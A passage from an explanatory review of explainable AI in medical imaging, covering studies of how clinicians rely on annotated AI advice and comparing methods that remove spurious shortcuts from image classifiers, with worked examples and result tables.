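One of the larger experiments concerned bleeding inside the skull. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, recruited 125 participants from ten countries. Each reviewed 50 patients' head scans in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding, but didn't reduce reading time.

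Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives further figures from the version of this trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Of the participants, 50 were radiologists and 75 were less experienced, and the AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI. For example, a reader who is right 75 percent of the time unaided would be right about 85 percent of the time with such advice.

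This figure compares annotated advice with no advice, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the annotations. Most of the gain could come from the prediction itself. The figure also covers only cases where the AI was right. To judge whether annotations help people find errors, one would compare annotated with plain advice on cases where the AI was wrong.

It's also doubtful whether the trial provides any evidence about attribution methods. Gaube and colleagues describe the explanations only as annotations, and Yesil describes them as annotated overlays. They might equally have been heatmaps calculated from a network or outlines of the suspected bleeding. An outline shows the reader where to look but needn't reveal how the model reached its answer, so it could be very helpful but no use for discovering that the model relies on, say, the make of the scanner.

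### Why better accuracy may not mean better error detection

Explanations can improve a doctor's accuracy just by making the doctor accept more of an AI's advice, even if they don't help the doctor recognise errors. Suppose a doctor answering yes-or-no questions accepts 80 percent of the AI's correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Explanations might raise both rates to 90 percent, or they might leave the rate for correct answers at 80 percent and cut the rate for wrong ones to 50 percent.

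| Reader | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Reader's accuracy if AI is right 80% of the time | Reader's accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without annotations | 80% | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| More willing to accept everything | 90% | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| Better at spotting errors | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |

Both changes raise accuracy from 68 to 74 percent while the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's accuracy falls to 50 percent, the first kind of reader gains nothing from the annotations, while the second kind still does much better than without them. Researchers can't tell these readers apart by their overall accuracy in an experiment with a mostly accurate AI, and the difference matters most on shifted data.

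The same arithmetic affects the trial's main conclusion, that ignoring good advice did more harm than following bad advice. If the AI gives 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct answers makes four mistakes, while one who accepts 30% of the wrong answers makes three. Rejecting good advice can therefore do more total harm even when readers are much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. The finding is useful to a hospital whose AI has similar accuracy, but it doesn't show how doctors treat AI in general.

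However, ignoring good advice does seem to be common. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals, across six diagnostic settings, made their own judgement before they saw the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and the larger problem was again that participants ignored good advice.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studied how radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine used advice when reading chest X-rays. Annotated advice marked the area of the X-ray that had supposedly determined the prediction. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the doctors who weren't radiologists read the X-rays significantly better with annotated advice, while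 the radiologists improved only slightly and not significantly. Some of the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and some as coming from a human expert, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to a marked area more than how well they can interpret a network's attribution scores.

Experiments with simulated advice have the same limitation, because a simulated assistant has no learned shortcut for an explanation to reveal. *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, an article in Applied Radiology, describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated assistant. Simulation lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, which is valuable for studying deference. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that developers should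 consider how different forms of explanation affect people's reliance on the advice.

### When explanations make people worse

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* summarises work published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, without an explanation. Users also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before they had formed their own view. The researchers suggest requiring users to commit to an initial diagnosis before the interface displays the AI's output.

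In that work, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when the images had atypical features or contained artefacts unrelated to the disease. A model may have learned to use such an artefact as a shortcut. If an explanation encourages people to defer to the AI in those cases, it weakens the human check where it is most needed.

Averages can also hide large differences between individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. The prediction alone reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but some did worse when they also saw the explanation. The explanations were prototypes, which are learned examples to compare with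 the scan, rather than heatmaps in the usual sense. The study was small, but it suggests that an explanation that helps one clinician may mislead another.

One possible reason for these mixed results is that checking takes effort. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were simpler than the task. When the explanations were as complex as the task, people continued to accept wrong answers. Paying people for correct decisions also reduced overreliance.

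If this account is right, a marked area will help with some checks much more than others. When a model reports bleeding and marks a spot, a radiologist can check that spot for blood much faster than searching the whole scan. When the model wrongly reports no bleeding, there may be nothing to mark, and the radiologist still has to search the whole scan. A heatmap also helps little when a diagnosis depends on the overall shape of an organ, because the radiologist still has to assess the shape. None of these checks shows whether the model reached a correct answer for a bad reason.

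### Trust is not accuracy

Many user studies measure only what participants think of an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 participants rated heatmaps from networks trained on images altered to fool them, with smoothed activations in an early layer. This training produces cleaner gradient heatmaps, which participants found more trustworthy and more sufficient as explanations.

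The networks behind them were less accurate on ordinary pictures, however. The table compares networks with normal training and with the special training.

| Pictures | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, special training |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 89.9% | 80.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.9% | 80.8% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNette) | 96.3% | 66.6% |

The special training made the networks much harder to fool with altered images on the first two collections. But someone who chose between networks by how trustworthy their heatmaps looked might well choose the one that makes more mistakes. The ratings are evidence that people like clean heatmaps, but not that people can use them to find a fault.

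Research on doctors has often measured whether explanations increase trust in AI, but not whether the extra trust is deserved. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Explanations were associated with higher trust in four of them, had little or no significant effect in two, and gave no clear result in one. In one survey of pathologists, 70 percent agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10 percent disagreed.

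Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is right. In the blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants also gave something close to a trust rating, but the researchers knew which models were faulty, so they could tell when a high rating was a mistake. Participants without explanations were willing to recommend the faulty models, and SmoothGrad made them less willing. In a survey where higher trust counted as success, this result would have counted as a failure of SmoothGrad, although it was the closest the heatmaps came to being useful.

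Confidence can mislead in the same way. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became more confident when the advice was annotated, but their accuracy hardly changed. Explanations also made the sonographers more confident, presumably including some whose estimates got worse. A doctor who is more confident in an unchanged diagnosis may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Preferences affect whether people use a tool at all. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried simulated tools for judging how far a cancer had spread. They were more likely to adopt a tool with any of three kinds of explanation than one with none. They liked the simplest kind for its ease of use, although it contained the least information, and many felt that the more detailed explanations weren't worth the effort. A developer who follows these preferences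 will probably build an explanation that doctors look at, but testing whether it helps them catch the model's mistakes requires cases where the model is wrong.

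## Whether correcting a model improves results on unseen data

A developer who finds a shortcut can try to remove it, which a doctor using a finished model usually can't. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor measure of whether this worked, because a good correction may lower it. In the invented ship example, turning the tag model into the hull model would lower accuracy by one point on the held-out photographs and raise it by 44 points on shifted data.

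It is also hard to tell how much of an improvement is due to the heatmap, because most corrections also need edited pictures, an expert's judgement, or labels for the pictures that contain the cue.

### Changing the training data

The simplest correction is to delete the affected pictures and retrain. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards any useful information in them, and that retraining a large model can be very expensive. If the ship model's training data had the same make-up as its held-out data, deleting every tagged photograph would leave 50 ferries and 950 cargo ships.

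Reweighting keeps all the pictures but makes the rare combinations count for more. Enouen and Galhotra did this after their students had marked the suspicious concepts. Their program records how strongly each marked concept responds to each training picture. It then makes a copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between concept and class, and trains a classifier to tell the copy from the original. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a picture's record comes from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight in retraining is

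$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Ferries without a tag make up 2.5 percent of the original ship data and 25 percent of the shuffled copy, so each gets a weight of 10. Tagged ferries make up 47.5 percent of the original and 25 percent of the copy, so each gets a weight of 0.53. The 50 untagged ferries then count for as much in total as the 950 tagged ones. With this method, a person judges at most a few hundred concepts, and the network labels the individual pictures.

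Two standard methods need a label for each picture's group, meaning its combination of class and cue. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues used on the bird photographs, gives more weight during training to whichever groups have the highest error. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from every group, on the assumption that the network has already learned the legitimate features but gives them too little weight in that layer. It can use only as many pictures per group as the smallest group contains, which would be 50 in the ship example. Neither method uses a heatmap, though someone may have used one to find out which cue to label.

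### Penalising the heatmap

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made the explanation part of training. A person marks the features that shouldn't matter, by setting $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

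where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises large gradients on the forbidden features, and the third keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. The method doesn't require large gradients on the relevant features, because even a good model has small gradients when it is far from changing its answer.

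In one test, handwritten digits had a grey square in a corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network with ordinary training was 99.6 percent accurate on the training pictures and 55 percent on the test pictures, compared with 96 percent on test digits without squares. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame the problem. In another test, either of two rules, one of them about the corners, would classify small coloured pictures perfectly. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule, and a penalty on the corners produced the other rule. Marking 50 pictures, 0.2 percent of the data, was enough if every training step included marked pictures.

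They also suggest a procedure for when nobody knows which features to forbid. The program trains one model, forbids the features with the largest gradients, trains a second model, and so on. An expert then chooses among models that are about equally accurate but use different rules. On the coloured pictures, the first two models used the two different rules. This is one of the few proposals for handling an unknown cue, although the expert still has to recognise the bad rule.

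A network can easily satisfy a penalty on gradients while still depending on a cue such as a tag. If its response to the tag has levelled off, the gradient is zero and there is no penalty. With two classes, the penalised gradient equals $(1 - 2p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits, where $p$ is the probability of one class, so a network can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident. Anders and colleagues object more generally that a better heatmap doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using the cue, because researchers have altered models to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing their predictions.

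### Removing the cue inside the network

Anders and colleagues proposed correcting the activations instead, with methods they call Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). These need a concept activation vector $v$ for the cue, scaled to length 1. The projective version, P-ClArC, replaces the activations $a$ of one layer with

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the cue. The first term removes the part of $a$ that lies along the cue's direction. The second puts the clean average in its place.

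Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for the shape of a ship and the second for a tag, so the tag's direction is $v = (0, 1)$. A tagged picture has activations $(2, 5)$, and the clean average is $z = (1.5, 1)$. Removing the picture's component along $v$ leaves $(2, 0)$, and adding the clean average's component, $(0, 1)$, gives $(2, 1)$, which removes the tag without changing the shape. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, instead sets $z$ to the average for tagged pictures, so that every picture seems to have a tag. The developer then retrains the later layers, which can no longer use the tag to tell the classes apart.

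Projection damages legitimate features if the cue's estimated direction isn't perpendicular to them. If the developer estimated $v$ from too few pictures and got $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same tagged picture would become $(-0.1, 2.2)$, which loses the shape and keeps some of the tag. P-ClArC also changes untagged pictures. With this direction, an untagged ship with activations $(4, 1)$ would become $(3.1, -0.2)$.

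A direction that is exactly right for one class can be wrong for another. In the horse-and-tag network, adding a tag to a horse changes the hidden activations from $(1, 2)$ to $(4, 1)$, so the direction is $(3, -1)$ before scaling. P-ClArC with this direction gives a tagged horse the activations of an untagged one, and the output falls from 6 to 5, as it should. But for a tag without a horse, the activations change from $(3, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the output falls only from 3 to 2.2, when it should fall to 0. P-ClArC also makes the same correction for every class, although a cue that is spurious for one class may be legitimate evidence for another.

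Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the cue:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a[\,m \cdot f(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(a)$ contains the class scores and $m$ contains a weight for each class. If one score is $a_1 + 0.5a_2$ and $v$ is $(0, 1)$, the sensitivity is 0.5. Training pushes it towards zero, and the network can learn to rely more on $a_1$. Setting a class's weight in $m$ to zero exempts that class. For example, a developer could correct the effect of VGG-16's watermark channel on the class "safe" without correcting its effect on "puma". The penalty still acts on a gradient, so it can miss a flat response, as before. But it applies to a concept rather than a region, so it can deal with a colour cast that covers the whole picture.

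### Adding counterfactual images

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) gives the network new pictures that contradict the shortcut. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. The procedure has four steps:

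1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to a training picture that changes the model's answer. The result is called a counterfactual.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the picture now really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the program adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the model on the larger dataset.

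If a model recognises ferries by the agency's name, the generator can make it classify a cargo ship as a ferry by adding the name to the corner of the picture. The expert labels the picture as a cargo ship, so the training data gain a cargo ship with the agency's name, a kind of picture they lacked. The share of counterfactuals that the expert accepts, called feedback accuracy, also lets the developer measure progress without group labels.

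CFKD doesn't use attribution maps. Bender and colleagues consider this an advantage, because heatmaps can fail to show a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and can't mark a feature that is absent. If CFKD works well, that is evidence for explanations in a broad sense, but not for LRP or any other attribution method.

### A comparison with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods on small, badly skewed datasets. They call their paper a reproducibility study, but Bender is also an author of CFKD, and Delzer is an author of its 2025 version, so it isn't an independent test of that method. These were the datasets:

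| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Strength of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early or a growing stage? | Size of the follicle |

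The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98 percent of each class. In the asymmetric version, one value of the cue appeared in half of one class and 2 percent of the other. In both versions, each rare group had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Follicles has 1,507 pictures and a milder, natural imbalance.

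Ordinary validation accuracy barely revealed the problem. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network was 99.0 percent accurate on validation images but 55.3 percent accurate on a test set with equal groups. The next table gives test accuracy in percent after correction. Every method except CFKD used the true group labels. Each cell lists the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy.

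| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
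| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
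| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best group average in six of the nine rows. Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods (the two ClArC methods and CFKD) generally did better than the other two. This is true of the group averages, whose means over all nine rows are 84.1 percent for CFKD, 78.9 for RR-ClArC and 75.2 for P-ClArC, against 71.3 for Group DRO and 68.8 for DFR.

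The results are less clear for worst-group accuracy, where Group DRO and P-ClArC are about equal, with means of 48.4 and 47.9 percent. On the three sets of medical images, Group DRO's mean is 65.4 percent and CFKD's is 49.6. CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers couldn't explain why because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue looked realistic. They corrected only one network per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

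The set-up put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images the network hasn't seen, but the researchers had none to spare, so they used 32 of its training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left little to learn from them. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images and came second. Developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but the researchers used it to correct a network that was already trained.

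CFKD, however, had a very good teacher. In place of a human expert, the researchers used a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. It judged four counterfactuals for each training and validation picture, or about 4,000 for most of the datasets, whereas labelling every picture by group would have taken 1,000 judgements. Some of CFKD's lead may therefore come from the teacher's extra information. Researchers could test this by giving the other methods an equal amount of expert work, for instance to collect and label more pictures from the rare groups.

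The results in this table did not use LRP heatmaps. The ClArC methods computed the cue's direction from true labels and activations, and CFKD used generated images. The table shows how well a developer can remove a cue that someone has already identified, or that a good teacher can recognise.

### Group labels from heatmaps

Delzer and Bender then repeated the corrections with labels they obtained by sorting heatmaps with SpRAy. They couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine datasets: both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. The next table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, over the other five.

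| Method | Group average, true labels | Group average, SpRAy labels | Worst group, true labels | Worst group, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6 | 65.7 | 44.0 | 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 71.0 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| P-ClArC | 77.6 | 74.3 | 52.0 | 41.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 | 75.8 | 57.8 | 48.4 |

The uncorrected networks averaged 63.7 percent over the groups and 22.3 percent on the worst group, so even imperfect labels from heatmaps helped considerably. This is the study's best evidence that attribution can help correct a model, but the comparison favors attribution because it leaves out the datasets where SpRAy failed. With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC no longer did better than Group DRO on the worst group.

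The labels were almost perfect for Squares, where the cue was simple. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling people with a strong watermark, but only six belonged there. Every picture had a watermark that varied only in strength, and the true group contained just ten pictures. This may explain why SpRAy did poorly here, even though its original success was finding a tag in the corner of pictures.

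Even these labels took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand. They tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. Heatmaps that looked clear to people didn't necessarily produce good groups, and on Squares some poor-looking ones worked very well.

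Some of the groupings counted as SpRAy's failures may have reflected cues the network really used. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared only in healthy tissue, and on Blond by background colour. The researchers counted these groupings as errors because they weren't based on the planted cues. They had no labels for the other cues, so they couldn't test whether correcting for them would help.

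### Choosing the corrected model

A developer also has to choose among many settings for the correction, such as different layers and penalty strengths. Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the best group average on the validation data, where a rare group had only two pictures. A network that recognises such pictures 30 percent of the time has about a 9 percent chance of getting both right, so if a developer tries 100 such settings, about nine will get a perfect score on that group.

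This happened on Follicles, where the researchers' rule selected a P-ClArC model with a group average of 76.6 percent on the test data, although another way of calculating the cue's direction would have given 81.1. It also happened on symmetric Smiling, where RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels reached only 57.0 percent, although one of its 20 best candidates on the validation data did about as well on the test data as the model corrected with true labels. The noisy labels were therefore good enough to correct the network but not to identify the corrected version. The problem affected DFR and Group DRO less because they had few settings to tune.

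### Using attribution to decide where to edit

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, gave attribution a narrower job. Their method starts with pairs of pictures, one with a known cue and a cleaned copy without it. It then edits one layer so that the picture with the cue produces the same activations there as the clean copy. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $k^*$ its input from the picture with the cue, the new weights are

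$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the layer's usual inputs, which helps preserve its response to them. The method chooses the vector $\Lambda$ to produce the desired activations. To decide which layer to edit, the program calculates integrated gradients from the picture with the cue to the clean copy. In every layer, the scores add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. The program edits the layer that scores highest in the direction of the planned edit, and repeats the process if necessary.

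One test used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Clean copies used | All pictures | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0 | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Ordinary retraining | 20 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Edit of the last layer | 10 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
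| Edit of layers chosen by attribution | 10 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

The edited model relies much less on the patches, since the gap between its results on pictures with and without them shrank from 26 points to 1.5. The gap shrank because the model lost the advantage it had on pictures with patches, and it didn't get better at recognising lesions without them. The edit is still worthwhile if a patch might appear beside a malignant lesion, which the original model could call benign, but the table includes no such pictures.

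The last two rows show what attribution adds more directly than most studies do, because both edits used the same number of clean copies. Choosing layers by attribution reduced the remaining gap from 4.5 points to 1.5, though some of that reduction could come from repeating the edit in several layers. Attribution was also not used to find the patches, which someone had to recognise and remove by hand.

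In another test, Yang and colleagues added a pattern to some pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on that class's pictures without the pattern from 94.4 to 16.9 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.0 to 88.3 percent, because it also counts the other nine classes. P-ClArC did much better for Delzer and Bender, who searched for the best layer and retrained the layers after it.

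### Better heatmaps without better predictions

These corrections would be easier to check if models whose heatmaps mark the right area also performed better on shifted data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected to find this relationship but mostly did not, as they report in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

One study used masks that show which part of a picture should matter, and compared five ways to make a network ignore the rest. "Masked" training shuffles the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff trains the network to produce similar activations for the original and the shuffled picture, and an adversarial method does much the same with the help of a second network. Right for the Right Reasons and GradMask both penalise gradients outside the mask, with GradMask using the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

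In artificial pictures of crosses with a misleading box in one corner, the networks with better heatmaps did better on shifted data. The researchers then tested chest X-rays. For an enlarged heart, 90 percent of the training scans with the condition came from one of two collections, and in the test data 90 percent came from the other. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The table gives the AUROC on these shifted data and the overlap between the mask and the brightest parts of the integrated-gradients heatmap, measured as the area the two share divided by the area that either covers. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

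| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff made the greatest improvement on pneumonia, from far below chance to 0.68, but its heatmaps moved further from the areas radiologists had marked. On the heart scans, its heatmaps were by far the best, but it did slightly worse than masked training, whose heatmaps were only a little better than the ordinary network's. A developer who chose a model by its heatmaps would have chosen badly on pneumonia and gained little on the heart scans.

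Correcting for a shortcut that a model doesn't have may also make the model worse. When the disease was not linked to the source of the scan, the ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the heart scans and ActDiff only 0.63. On pneumonia, the figures were 0.76 and 0.60.

These experiments give only limited evidence that the link between heatmaps and results is weak. The heart mask was only a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, and a hospital's equipment can also affect the pixels inside the circle. On pneumonia, none of the heatmaps overlapped the marked areas by more than 8 percent, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of good heatmaps. The poor results for Right for the Right Reasons may be partly due to its settings. Ross and colleagues mostly used a penalty strength of 1,000, whereas Viviano and colleagues tried values up to 10, although the right value depends on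 the data.

Viviano and colleagues say that they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts, and that others should study different settings before drawing strong conclusions. They also tuned their models on validation data with the same reversed link as the test data. A developer who has such data can measure whether a correction worked, without consulting a heatmap.
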